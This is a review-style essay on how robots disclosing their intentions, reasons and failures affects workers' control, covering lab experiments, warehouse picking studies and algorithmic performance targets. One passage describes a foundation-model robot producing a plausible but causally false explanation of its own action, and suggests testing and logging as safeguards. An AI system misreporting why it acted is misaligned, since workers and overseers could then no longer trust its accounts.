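Both the sparse and the rich versions showed the user which object the robot was heading for. The user needs this to decide whether to keep pushing the same way or push more clearly towards something else. The robot's command, u_r, depends only on the top guess. If the software gives the bottle 60 per cent, the arm heads for the bottle whether the can has 25 or 35 per cent, and a user who wants the bottle does the same thing in both cases. Seeing the runner-up would matter when two objects are nearly tied, because the guess may soon change, but such moments may have been too rare to show in the averages.

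Extra information also takes attention. One participant liked the confidence numbers when shelving because they helped them follow the robot's reasoning, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Speech demanded more attention because a listener cannot skip ahead. When the robot's guess changed quickly, the rich voice kept reading out probabilities that were going out of date, and one participant found it too distracting to concentrate on the task. Some participants liked the sparse voice because it let them watch the objects instead of the tablet.

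The evidence on trust is less clear than the paper's summary of it. On a seven-point scale, the sparse display raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 in the sorting task and from 4.40 to 5.28 in the shelving task. Only the increase in the sorting task was significant after correction for multiple tests. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task, but gains of 0.96 and 0.88 are too similar to support that. They also suggest that the rich display strengthened trust in the simpler scene, but no display raised trust significantly there.

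The change in preferences is stronger evidence that the scene matters. Thirteen of the 25 participants chose the rich display for shelving, but only four chose it for sorting. Clutter is the obvious explanation, though the tasks also differed in the number of categories and in whether the order was fixed. Participants knew which interface they were testing, and some may have favoured the one that looked most advanced.

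This study is relevant to worker control because participants could see the software's mistake on the display and correct it with a joystick. Participants in Dragan and colleagues' tea-making study had no way to make such a correction. But because everyone in this study had the joystick, it cannot show how useful the display would be to someone who was only allowed to watch.

### When a forecast becomes an instruction

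Showing users a guess about them on the tablet helped, but pedestrians may react differently. In *Your Way Or My Way*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2023) put 20 people in virtual reality with a mobile robot that showed nothing, its own intended path, or both that path and the one it predicted for the pedestrian. The path displays significantly raised trust. According to Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, seeing the robot's path in this experiment also raised people's sense of agency, while seeing their own predicted path lowered it, perhaps because they felt unconsciously controlled.

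The second finding, the drop in the sense of agency, is uncertain. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues list agency among the things they studied but report a significant gain only for trust. Glawe and colleagues also describe the two paths as alternatives, whereas in the abstract the predicted path was always shown together with the robot's own. The drop, if it is real, therefore comes from adding the predicted path to a display that already showed the robot's path, in a single experiment with 20 people.

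It would not mean that people had less control, because a line on the ground doesn't stop anyone from walking somewhere else. The University of Sydney's *path prediction visualisation*, a summary from the researchers' own design lab, also reports that the displays encouraged people to explore, presumably by changing course to see what the robot would do. People who do this learn that they can make the forecast wrong.

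In the assembly cell they might find out the opposite. Suppose the system predicts that the worker will take part B and a projector lights up B with the words "yours next". What the worker learns by reaching for A instead depends on how the robot uses the prediction:

- If the robot waits to see where the worker's hand goes and then takes the other part, ignoring the light costs nothing, and it really is a forecast.
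- If the robot has already set off for A, ignoring the light causes the 20-second clash from the earlier example. A worker with a quota will soon do as the light says.
- If software also logs every departure from the prediction and a supervisor reads the log, the light is an instruction even when the robot gives way.

In the second case, the system's accuracy can also rise because the worker adapts to the robot. Suppose a worker left alone takes B in 60 cycles out of 100, so a system that always predicts B is right 60 per cent of the time. Once the robot acts on the prediction and the worker gives up A to avoid clashes, the system is right every time. An engineer would think the model had improved, and if it were retrained on the new records, it would learn that this worker always prefers B.

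Switching off the light would not solve this, because the robot would still set off for A and the worker would lose the only warning. People might well report a stronger sense of agency with the light off, which is a good reason not to make that feeling the goal. A lower score can accurately reflect that the robot has in fact decided. The better remedy is for the robot to wait, or for the worker to have an easy way to correct the prediction before the robot moves.

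### Displays that people can act on

*Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* proposed a similar remedy in 2026, a display on which people can change the robot's plan as well as see it. In one scenario, a worker on an assembly job is busy with their own subtask and only occasionally glances at the robot, which may bring the wrong part, arrive too early or block the next work area. The paper suggests showing each planned action in the headset as an object the worker can manipulate to give the robot a different target, pause it, or push its path out of their way.

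A headset can also record where the worker looks and points and send this to the robot. The paper warns against treating these signals as reliable measures of intent. A worker who glances at part A may be choosing it or checking that it won't roll off the bench. If the robot acted on every glance, the worker would have to control where they look as well as what they do with their hands.

The paper reports no experiment with such an augmented reality display, and it concedes that ordinary displays can do much of the same job. Augmented reality is worth its cost when the information has to appear on a particular part or region, or when the worker moves around. With two parts on a bench, a light and a button beside each would probably be enough. With either kind of display, corrections have to be quick, because a worker with four spare seconds per cycle can tap a part but can hardly redraw a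 path.

### What a short session leaves out

Warehouse workers may spend years beside the machines, as Fraune and Knepper point out, and a signal could become more or less useful over that time. Someone who has watched the robot follow the nearest-part rule for a month may no longer need the light. After an engineer retrains the robot, that worker may need the light again but have stopped looking at it.

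Participants in short sessions are also less likely to see errors. If a light is wrong one time in 20 and each trial gives one signal, more than half of the people in a 12-trial session, the length Belsare and colleagues used, would never see it fail (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). A worker who does 500 cycles in a shift would see about 25 failures. Trust ratings from the session would be a poor guide to that worker's trust after a week, or to whether they still relied on the light.

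Laboratory volunteers who dislike a robot can say so on a form and go home, but workers often cannot leave. Fraune and Knepper note that robots may stay whether or not the people beside them like it, if managers have decided that the machines raise productivity. An employee who finds a talking robot unbearable may have to listen to it for eight hours unless they have been given a way to turn its speech off.

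Most of these tasks also involved one person and one robot. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) describes the same limitation in displays on automated vehicles, which designers often develop for one-to-one encounters with a clear right of way. On a shop floor, several robots may signal at once, and workers have to know which signals are meant for them.

The experiments also cannot show who benefits from better coordination. If an early signal saves one second in each of a shift's 500 cycles, it frees a little over eight minutes. In the laboratory, this appears as smoother collaboration. In a factory, the employer can leave those minutes to the worker as slack or shorten each cycle by a second. If the cycle is shortened, the worker knows more about the robot than before but has less time to act on that knowledge.

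## Experiments on explaining the robot's reasons, rules and failures

A light that marks the robot's next part doesn't show a worker why the robot chose it. Researchers have also had robots state reasons, but nearly always for one action at a time. None of the experiments below gave people a robot's complete decision rule and then tested whether they could predict its choices in new situations. One came close by having a cobot list the parts its rules allowed next. There is therefore much less evidence on disclosing rules than on disclosing reasons.

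### Who gets the blame

In *Who Should I Blame?*, one of the earliest experiments on the subject, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and took less for themselves. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations had a larger effect when the robot was more autonomous.

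In a later experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, described by NC State, people usually blamed the robot if the researchers had told them it was autonomous and the human only monitored it. Gillan wondered whether employers would want efficient robots that get blamed for errors, since that makes it harder to hold employees accountable.

A robot's explanation can also shift blame to the worker. If the arm drops a part and the screen shows "part out of position", the worker who placed it will probably have to answer for it, even if a better gripper would have held the part. The message may be true but leave out other true reasons, and the company that writes the messages decides which reason appears.

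### A cobot that lists its options

Bagheri, De Winter and Vanderborght (2022), in *Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether explanations help non-programmers teach a cobot to assemble the Cranfield benchmark, a standard test assembly with nine parts. Sixteen constraints, such as "shaft before pendulum", specify which parts must come before others. The researchers withheld five from the cobot, so it could fit a part too early and get stuck with others left over. The participant then chose a missing instruction from three options on the screen, one of them correct, and the cobot started again. Finishing the assembly took three correct instructions.

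The experiment ran online during the pandemic, with recorded videos of the arm. Participants could press a button labelled "Why did you select this object?" Half always got the answer "I am programmed to select this object". The others saw which parts were already in place and which the cobot could fit next.

Eighteen of the 21 people who saw the list taught the cobot without a mistake, compared with nine of the 21 who got the empty answer. Someone guessing would get all three instructions right about 4 per cent of the time. Bagheri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the groups, but an exact test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.009. They discarded 29 of the 71 sessions, including those in which the participant never pressed the button, so the result applies to people who ask for explanations.

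A worker who presses the button is asking for a reason, but the answer is closer to a rule. It names every part the cobot may fit next without explaining why the cobot took this one. The constraints put the base plate first and the top plate last. They also put the separator after both square pegs and the pendulum after the shaft, which allows 840 of the 5,040 possible orders for the seven parts in between. Someone who knew all 16 constraints could tell which moves were wrong, but not which of five parts the cobot would fit after the base plate. That was enough to spot missing constraints, but a worker who has to keep a hand out of the arm's way would also need to know which part comes next.

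Workers could also be given a choice among those 840 orders without spoiling the product. Participants could change what the cobot knew, which is more control than most experiments give, but only by choosing an instruction that the researchers had written. A worker who wanted the shaft installed early, because it is awkward to reach later, could not ask for that.

People who got the list did not rate the explanations as more satisfying, or the cobot as more trustworthy, than people who got the empty answer. Bagheri and colleagues suspected this was because participants had nothing to compare their version with, so they showed both answers side by side to 25 new people, who clearly preferred the list. Workers on a real line normally see only one version, so an employer's survey could find them satisfied with empty explanations, even though people who got the empty answer were half as likely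 to teach the cobot correctly.

### Reasons for single actions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, compared a robot that states what it is doing with one that adds why. Seventy-two people played an online search-and-rescue game with a virtual robot called RescueBot, in which the pair had ten minutes to find eight victims and deliver them in a set order. RescueBot came in four versions:

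- One stayed silent unless it needed the person's help.
- One reported its actions and what it had found.
- One added a reason to each report.
- One adapted, giving most reasons only once and sending only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

Each person worked with one version in two games. In the easier game, the person and the robot each had their own four victims. In the other, they shared one list, and RescueBot could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls.

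Participants trusted all three communicating versions more than the silent one, but giving reasons did not detectably increase trust compared with reporting actions alone. Reasons did affect reliance, which Verhagen and colleagues measured as the share of victims whom the participant found first but RescueBot rescued. Participants relied more on either version that gave reasons than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive version than on the one that only reported actions. Communication style had no detectable effect on team performance or workload.

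Most of the reasons explained a single event. For example, RescueBot said that a victim was not in an area because it had searched the whole area. But one reason amounted to a rule, because whenever RescueBot set off to search, it said it had picked the closest unsearched area, much as the robot in the assembly cell picks the nearer part. The adaptive version kept giving this reason after dropping most of the others, so participants could have learned the rule within a few trips. In the easier game, the researchers asked participants what RescueBot would do next, but they averaged the answers with those to seven other questions, mostly about what RescueBot had already done or found, so the scores do not separately measure whether anyone had learned to predict it.

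A similar problem affects the scores in the harder game, where people whose robot always gave reasons answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, against 56 per cent of those with the silent robot. Two of the eight questions asked which victims RescueBot could not carry and which it could not identify, and its reasons gave the answers. Those two questions were worth 25 points, so the reasons would account for the whole 15-point gap if they raised the share of correct answers to them from 40 to 100 per cent. Knowing a robot's limits is useful to a worker, but it does not show that the worker understands how the robot chooses.

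### A robot that leaves the agreed route

RescueBot's behaviour never surprised participants, because they had no plan to compare it with. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) studied a robot that broke an agreement. In a virtual military mission, 82 people, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. The researchers showed them the route beforehand, stressed that they must keep to it, and led them along it once in training. In the mission itself, the robot headed for a riverbed instead of the bridge.

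The robot said nothing to half of the participants. It gave the others short spoken updates and, at the turn, told them it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. After the turn, trust fell among participants with the silent robot but held steady among those who heard the explanation. On a seven-point scale, trust was 1.2 points higher in the group that heard the explanation just after the turn and still 0.8 points higher at the end.

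The spoken message gave both a reason and the next move, a right turn, while the silent robot gave neither, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of giving a reason from that of announcing the move. Kox and colleagues also considered that a speaking robot might earn trust by its voice alone, but thought this unlikely because the routine updates had made no difference in training.

The researchers also varied how the mission ended. Half of the participants learned that the shortcut had got them there two minutes early. The others learned that the mission had failed because the riverbed had not dried out fully and quicksand blocked the way. The outcome strongly affected trust, but explaining the robot's choice gave about the same advantage in trust whether the reason proved right or wrong. With groups of about 20 people, the study could have missed a difference. Participants could not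 have checked the reason when they heard it, because the river was out of sight at the turn.

Participants could not have acted on it either, because they had to stay close to the robot and it could not wait for them. Kox and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose two remedies. The robot could ask permission before it departs from the plan, or people could agree beforehand on when it may do so. The second proposal is closer to rule disclosure than anything the experiment tested, and it would give people a say in the rule. In the assembly cell, people might agree that the robot swaps subtasks only when a part is missing.

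### Requests that people can refuse

Workers are more likely to face a robot whose requests they can refuse. In *How Humans Comply With a (Potentially) Faulty Robot*, Simon, Guérin and colleagues (2023) examined how an operator in an industrial setting responds to such a request from a robot they call "myopic", because its request may rest on partial information. They varied two kinds of transparency and looked at how much people trusted the request and how risky they thought it was, both of which earlier research had found to influence compliance. Robot-to-human transparency covers what the robot discloses about itself, and robot-of-human transparency covers what it discloses about its understanding of the person.

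The robot's information about the worker could matter a good deal at a workbench, but the other experiments in this section largely ignore it. Suppose the robot in the assembly cell asks the worker to take part B, and the screen shows that the system has registered the worker as idle. A worker who is tightening a screw that the camera cannot see can then tell that the request is based on a mistake. An explanation of the robot's own state, however detailed, would not have revealed this.

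Whether workers would then refuse is less certain. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, a home robot that either worked properly or behaved erratically made some unusual requests of people. The faults lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but hardly changed whether they did what it asked. Whether they could undo the effects of a request mattered more. Simon, Rauffet and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance*, describe the experimental results on the role of risk in compliance as unclear. An employer therefore cannot assume that workers who report distrusting a robot in a questionnaire will stop it when it goes wrong.

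### What a failure message gives back

Glawe and colleagues measured perceived autonomy directly. In their virtual warehouse, 39 people had to put a package on a table. When they pulled a lever, a cobot several metres high was supposed to fetch the package from a shelf and hand it over. In four of the six tasks the cobot failed, either because its gripper stopped working or because its arm hit a second shelf and knocked it down. After half of these failures, a screen beside the cobot explained what had happened and what to do next. After every failure, the participant climbed a staircase and fetched the package.

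After each task, participants rated six statements about autonomy, such as "I feel like I was able to be myself in this task", and a set about trust, from 1 (no agreement) to 6 (full agreement).

| | Perceived autonomy | Trust in the cobot |
|---|---|---|
| No failure (average of two tasks) | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| Gripper fails, no message | 3.51 | 2.79 |
| Arm knocks over a shelf, no message | 3.34 | 2.35 |
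| Gripper fails, message | 3.71 | 2.93 |
| Arm knocks over a shelf, message | 3.64 | 2.76 |

Averaged over the two kinds of failure, perceived autonomy fell from 4.34 to about 3.43 without a message and to about 3.68 with one. The message recovered a little over a quarter of the loss in perceived autonomy and about a fifth of the loss in trust. A severe failure damaged trust more than a mild one, but perceived autonomy did not differ significantly between the two. Glawe and colleagues attribute the similar autonomy ratings to the participant having to do the same thing after either failure.

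The message raised participants' feeling of autonomy without adding a choice, since they could finish only by using the stairs whether or not they received it. That feeling had fallen when the cobot failed, and the message partly reversed the fall, but the failure had not removed a choice either. Before the main tasks, the experimenters had let participants practise both ways of getting a package and had then stressed that they should always use the cobot. Participants therefore had one permitted method while the cobot worked and one possible method after it failed. The failure made them do the job in a way they had not planned, with more effort.

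Glawe and colleagues discuss this gap, citing a study of Belgian prisoners in which perceived choice, which may differ from real choice, was associated with greater satisfaction of the need for autonomy. They conclude that perceiving a choice matters more than having one. That may well be true of how people feel, which the questionnaire measured, but it is not true of worker control.

The gain is also small enough to call for caution. A rise of 0.25 in the average of six answers means that a typical participant moved one or two answers up by a single step. The two tasks without failures differed from each other by 0.32 points, more than the gain from the message. Only three participants worked in production. The researchers also could not be sure that everyone read the screen, so the effect on those who read it may be larger.

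Failure messages are still useful, because someone standing next to a stopped arm and a fallen shelf needs to know whether it is safe to go near. To increase control as well, a message would have to include options, such as resetting the gripper, taking the stairs or starting on a different package. Glawe and colleagues suggest studying whether people keep more autonomy if they can resolve the failure themselves.

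### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

A detailed explanation might even leave people with less control. People tend to adjust too little from the first proposal they see, an effect called anchoring. An explanation strengthens this effect because it gives reasons for the robot's choice and usually none for the alternatives. A more detailed explanation also takes longer to rebut. A worker who would otherwise have thought about which subtask was easier on the shoulder may instead check whether part A really was nearer. If it was, the worker may sincerely agree with the choice, having judged it only by the robot's criterion.

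People cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A worker who reads "part A was nearer" can object that distance should not be the criterion. Whether an explanation anchors people to the robot's choice or helps them object probably depends on how much time they have and whether anyone will listen to their objections.

The experiment by Verhagen and colleagues is a partial test of the anchoring argument, because it measured what people did as well as what they felt. People relied on RescueBot more when it gave reasons, but they trusted it no more than when it only reported its actions, and the team performed no better. This is roughly what the argument predicts. However, people who learned that RescueBot was on its way to pick up a victim may simply have left it to finish and done something else, which is how Verhagen and colleagues interpret the result. The adaptive version,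 which gave fewer reasons, also produced at least as much reliance as the version that always gave them, so more detail did not clearly increase reliance.

The test is incomplete mainly because RescueBot gave no bad advice. To find out whether an explanation informs or persuades, a researcher has to include cases in which the robot is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes 100 suggestions, 80 good and 20 bad:

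| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions accepted (of 80) | 56 | 64 | 76 |
| Bad suggestions accepted (of 20) | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| All suggestions accepted | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 68 | 92 |

A study that counted only accepted suggestions would find the same increase, from 70 to 80, for both explanations. But the persuasive one makes people accept more suggestions, both good and bad, while the informative one makes them accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones. An increase in correct decisions is not enough to tell the explanations apart either. Because this robot is usually right, persuasion also raises the number of correct decisions, from 62 to 68.

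Other signs that an explanation informs the worker do not require counting errors. Such an explanation contains something the worker can check, unlike the remark about an unseen river, and its effect disappears when researchers replace it with an empty one. By the second test, the list in Bagheri and colleagues' first experiment informed people, since it improved their teaching, although the ratings did not reflect this.

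The table counts only right and wrong suggestions, but many of a worker's decisions are matters of preference. If the robot in the assembly cell proposes to take A because A is nearer, the proposal is not wrong, but the worker may still want A. Besides justifying the robot's choice, a useful explanation would tell the worker how to change it, for instance "I will take B if you reserve A".

### Robots with no written rule

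In each of the experiments described in detail above, the researchers knew what caused the robot's actions. Glawe and colleagues' cobot and Kox and colleagues' robot followed scripts, and RescueBot followed programmed rules. Bagheri and colleagues' cobot had learned its task through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. But the product had nine parts and the rewards came from written constraints, so the researchers could generate true explanations from those constraints. The cobot could explain its actions only after it had learned the task.

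None of this carries over easily to a robot that runs on a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on data from many tasks and then adapt to a particular job. The model may take in camera images and a typed instruction and output movements. Its "rule" is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights, so disclosing it in full would mean giving workers the weights, which would not help them.

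Developers can have the model, or a second model, generate a sentence about each action. The sentence may be fluent and relevant but wrong about the cause. Training rewards text that resembles a good explanation, and without a further check, the text need not match the computation that moved the arm. Suppose the robot in the assembly cell has learned to pick whichever part is more brightly lit, and the brighter part is usually also the nearer one. When it takes A, the screen reads "part A was nearer". That is true, but it is not why the robot took A. If a worker who wants A slides B closer to the gripper, the robot will still take A whenever A is more brightly lit.

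Someone with access to the cell can test such an explanation by changing one thing at a time. If the robot still takes A when B is nearer and the light is unchanged, distance was not the cause. If it switches to B when the lamp moves, the light probably was the cause. A worker on a short cycle has no time for these tests, so the supplier or the employer would have to run them before the robot reaches the line.

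Tests of this kind can also show how often the robot behaves in a given way, which can stand in for the missing rule. Suppose the supplier tries 60 layouts and the robot takes the nearer part every time. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 5 per cent, or 25 exceptions in a shift of 500 cycles. To be reasonably sure of no more than one exception a shift, the supplier would need about 1,500 trials without an exception. The trials would also have to resemble the worker's bench, including its lighting, and the supplier would have to repeat them after every retraining.

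A worker beside such a robot needs safeguards that do not depend on anyone knowing the rule. Explanations of the robot's safety reasoning, such as why it slowed down or refused an instruction, can help a worker notice that the robot has misjudged the scene. These explanations are as open to doubt as any other generated explanation, and errors in them are more dangerous. A message that the arm has stopped "because a person is near" might make someone believe that it will always stop for people.

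Logs are more dependable because they record events. A useful log would keep the camera images, the instruction, the chosen movement, any human input and the model version, all timestamped. After an accident, an investigator could replay the same images through the same version and change them one at a time, as in the test with the lamp. The investigator could not tell from the log alone why the robot acted, but without it nobody could find out later. Workers benefit only if they or their representatives can see the log. It may also record how fast they work and how often they intervene.

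The power to interrupt the robot at any time requires the least understanding from the worker, who can stop an arm that is coming too close without knowing why it is doing so. What the robot does after a stop is harder to predict with a learned policy than with a written rule. After a restart, the nearest-part robot sets off for the same part again. A learned policy responds to a new camera image, in which the worker's arm and the parts may have shifted slightly, so the robot may carry on, choose the other part or do something the worker has never seen. A stop button for such a robot would give the worker more control if the robot waited after a stop, showed its next movement and moved again only once the worker had accepted that movement or picked another.

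## Studies inside workplaces that use robots

Laboratory volunteers have no quota or supervisor to worry about when they press a stop button, so researchers need to interview and observe employees at work to find out whether they use the controls they have. However, workplaces seldom change one thing at a time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single change.

Skavron, Alce and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot collaboration at work*, reviewed 44 empirical studies of workplaces that use robots, published between 2014 and 2024 and covering many occupations. Workers' experiences depended partly on how the employer introduced the robot, what staff were told and whether they had a say. Robots also changed how teams worked together, and left individuals to cope with new responsibilities and ethical worries. The effects ranged from hardly any disruption to a thorough change in the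 work. Experiences differed in how much control workers had over the robot's use and how far the robot reshaped their core tasks.

How much a robot changes a job and how much say the worker has over the robot can vary separately. A robot that carries a warehouse worker's crates leaves most of the job as it was, while one that brings the shelves to the worker removes the walking. In both cases, the worker may or may not have a say in when the robot comes.

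This pattern comes from comparing separate studies, so it can't establish that control caused the better experiences. A technician who books a robot for an hour and a packer whose robot arrives every few seconds also differ in pay, training and status.

### Leading a robot or following it

Order picking means collecting the products for customers' orders from a warehouse's shelves. When a robot vehicle carries the crates, either the picker leads and the vehicle follows, or the vehicle leads and the picker follows. *In control or under control?* (Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster, 2026) examines this choice. The study is an experiment and has no warehouse sites. The researchers first circulated it as a working paper in 2021. Rotterdam School of Management, where the team is based, says its experiments on this question took place in a warehouse laboratory.

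In the 2021 version, pickers who led the vehicle were on average 8.3 per cent more productive, while those who followed it made 0.66 fewer errors per 20 minutes. If the difference in errors held for an eight-hour shift, a picker who led would make about 16 more errors than one who followed. The school also reports that the productivity gain depended on the picker's personality.

These figures come from *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom* (Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2024), which reused the design and added a second factor, the amount of work. The researchers recruited 352 students, with an average age of 18, from a Dutch vocational school for logistics. Each student picked either 77 or 231 products in a mock warehouse with four aisles.

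| | Picker follows | Picker leads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, 77 products | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| Correct picks, 231 products | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 77 products | 2.55 | 1.88 |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 231 products | 2.17 | 1.89 |

The heavier load reduced followers' accuracy by ten percentage points but barely affected leaders' accuracy. This contradicts the earlier experiment, in which followers were the more accurate group.

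It's less clear that the leaders had more control. Hosseini and colleagues told the leaders that they kept control over the process and that the vehicle was there to support them. They also told participants that the vehicle found its way by following their movements, but the researchers had programmed its movements in advance. They had also chosen the orders and laid out the same S-shaped route for everybody. The vehicle moved at the same speed for both groups and set off for the next shelf only when the picker tapped a screen to confirm a pick. Neither leaders nor followers could therefore change the route, and both groups could control the pace only by when they tapped the screen.

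Leaders and followers still differed greatly in how much autonomy they felt. Participants rated their autonomy from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I was in charge of the AGV" (the automated guided vehicle). The correlation Hosseini and colleagues report between these ratings and the assigned role implies a gap of about 1.9 points between leaders and followers, nearly half the length of the scale.

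The groups had different information. Leaders wore a phone that showed the next order as well as the current one, so they could prepare for the next shelf while still at the previous one. This early notice, which amounts to intent disclosure, may partly explain their better accuracy under a heavy load, as may the feeling of being in charge.

People don't always prefer to lead, either. In a companion experiment, Pasparakis and the same two co-authors found that introducing the robot raised pickers' job satisfaction whether they led or followed, but more when they followed. Like some of the participants who let a robot plan their Lego assembly, these pickers may have been glad to give up part of the job.

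### The robot and the software above it

Even when a picker really does lead the vehicle, walking in front affects only the vehicle's movements, and the order list still determines where the picker goes.

The lower layer is the robot's own motion, meaning its path, its speed, where it stops and when it gives way. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Can Improve How Humans and Robots Work* distinguishes automated guided vehicles, which mainly follow predefined paths under central control, from autonomous mobile robots, which use sensors to plan their own routes as they go. Guided vehicles are easier to predict, but a worker can get used to either type by watching it.

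Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or evaluate work. In a warehouse where people and robots pick orders together, this software assigns orders and robots to pickers, sequences the work, and sets how many picks an hour are enough. *Picking the best bot* (Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster, 2025) models one such decision, whether pickers switch between robots or stay with the same one, and compares the policies by throughput, the amount of work the warehouse completes. A picker who has just got used to one robot may care about this decision for other reasons, but can't learn the policy by studying the robot because it is set in separate software.

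The power to stop a robot also belongs to the lower layer. When a picker halts a robot that has come too close, the hourly target usually isn't reduced to allow for the lost time. At a target of 330 picks an hour, a 90-second stop leaves the picker about eight picks behind.

### One picking station

Suppose robots carry racks of goods to a picker at a station. Each rack stops on the same floor marking, a light shows which compartment to pick from, and a screen shows the product and quantity. When the picker confirms, the rack leaves on the same side each time and the next one takes its place. After an hour, the picker can predict every movement the robots make at the station.

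The times and targets in this example are invented. The robots take 4 seconds to change racks. On Monday the target is 300 picks an hour, or one every 12 seconds, which leaves the picker 8 seconds to find, take and confirm each product. On Thursday the screen shows a target of 330, or one pick every 10.9 seconds. The robots still take 4 seconds, so the picker has 6.9 seconds. A 10 per cent rise in the target cuts the picker's time by nearly 14 per cent.

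Nothing at the station shows where the 330 came from. At least four rules could have produced it, and each would call for a different response:

| How the software might have set 330 | What happens if the picker reaches it | What the picker could usefully ask |
|---|---|---|
| The picker's own average last week (300) plus 10 per cent | Next week's target is 363 | Is there a ceiling? |
| The rate that the fastest quarter of pickers reached last week | Little changes, unless many others speed up too | Do the fastest pickers handle the same goods? |
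| A standard time for the goods due that day, which are small | The target falls when bulky goods return | Were Thursday's goods really smaller? |
| 26,400 picks to ship, divided among 10 pickers for 8 hours | Nothing, since the target depends on orders and staff | Can an eleventh picker join, which would bring it back to 300? |

The picker could learn the robots' behaviour so quickly because the robots repeat it about 300 times an hour. The target changes perhaps once a day or once a week, so there are few examples to learn from, and all four rules fit the first example. The picker could test a rule, for instance by working slowly for a week to see whether the target falls, but might lose a bonus or get a warning.

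Under the rule based on the picker's own average, every good week makes the next one harder, so pickers who know the rule have a reason to hold back. An employer might keep the rule secret to prevent this, but pickers who suspect such a rule may hold back under any of the four rules. A better remedy is to choose a rule that doesn't make work harder after a good week, which the employer can then safely explain.

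If a researcher rated this station only on whether the picker knows what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next, the station would score very well. The rating would not cover the part of the system that determines how hard the picker works.

### A parliamentary visit to Amazon

Seven members of the European Parliament's employment and social affairs committee raised much the same problem when they visited Amazon logistics centres in Mönchengladbach and Dortmund in Germany and Sosnowiec in Poland on 26 and 27 October 2026. They met workers and workers' representatives, and heard differing opinions about workload, performance monitoring, safety and the growing role of automated systems. *Kontrola warunków pracy w magazynach Amazona w Niemczech i w Polsce*, an article on the Polish legal news site Infor.pl, describes the visits and meetings, based on material from the Parliament's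 office in Poland.

The committee's chair, the Finnish left-wing politician Li Andersson, said afterwards that the delegation had concluded, like labour inspectors and others, that algorithmic management shapes working conditions but is hard to identify and even harder to assess. She said that workers do not know what data the company collects, what it uses the data for or how it sets performance norms. She also said that the newest logistics models, which make more use of algorithms, automation and robotics, did not appear to have reduced the pace or intensity of work.

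Amazon disputes the allegations about its employment practices and says it is committed to a safe working environment, competitive pay and career development. Infor.pl reports this as the company's general position, alongside an account of the committee's January 2026 hearing on Amazon. This position doesn't address Andersson's point about whether workers know how Amazon sets their norms.

Andersson's statement reports the finding of a political delegation and should be weighed differently from a study. The delegation saw three sites in two days, and the published account does not give the number of workers it met, how they were chosen or what they were asked. Andersson also concluded from the visit that the European Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act needs rules on algorithmic management covering all companies. She may still be right, since elected members can enter buildings and question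 a company that would turn a researcher away, and she cites inspectors who had reached the same view. But a reader can't tell from her statement whether nearly all the workers were uninformed or only those the delegation met.

A study could settle whether Andersson's description is fair. Researchers might pick 200 workers at random from the staff lists, ask each of them which data the system records and how it sets the target, and check the answers against the system's documentation. The description would be fair if 20 workers answered correctly and exaggerated if 120 did, though even then 80 people would lack information that affects their working day. The researchers would also have to find out whether those who answered wrongly had never been told or had been given a document they could not follow, because the remedies differ.

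Andersson also linked rising norms to mental health and safety at work. Health and injury records are a better test of that claim than a visit.

### Decisions made before the robot arrives

Much of a worker's control depends on choices that managers make months or years before anyone works beside the robot. In *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies*, Curzi, Callari and Lohse (2026) expect robots with better sensing and artificial intelligence to unsettle how factories allocate decision authority, the right to decide about tasks and the flow of production. They interviewed 26 managers in European manufacturing by video call between April and November 2024. The interviews did not measure decision authority, but they offer evidence about who exercised it while the robots were still being planned.

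Managers looked for tasks that might suit a robot, won support inside and outside the company, guided how work was first divided between people and robots, and tried to learn what workers knew from doing the job. To get money from senior leaders, they had to show that a robot would save money, raise output or improve ergonomics, or at least work reliably in a complicated process. One manager at a chemical company said his firm was installing robots because people who drill overhead for 40 years damage their shoulders and backs. The robots would be no faster than the workers, so the benefit was hard to put into a business case.

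A worker's say over the order of tasks will be even harder to include in the calculation than a benefit to workers' shoulders. Some managers did consider what the work would be like once the robots were in place. One who ran factory automation thought it could be a mistake to assign robots the tasks that give human workers a purpose, even where the robots were more effective.

These are managers' accounts of their own conduct, and no workers were interviewed to confirm or dispute them. Most of the workers concerned had little to report yet, because in 15 of the 26 interviews the manager's organisation was still running experiments or pilots. An engineer at a transport company described spending tens of millions over many years to get collaborative robots onto production lines, which had resulted in one installation.

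Berkers, Rispens and Le Blanc (2023), in *The role of robotization in work design*, compared how robots had changed the jobs of order pickers and packers in eight logistics warehouses. To become more efficient, all eight had automated whatever the technology could do, which sometimes left people with jobs made up of "left-over tasks". Only two had taken a bottom-up approach. In the other six, robots could still reduce physical and mental strain and give people a chance to learn new skills. But Berkers and colleagues warn that warehouses that neglect the quality of work risk creating simpler, more intense jobs with less autonomy.

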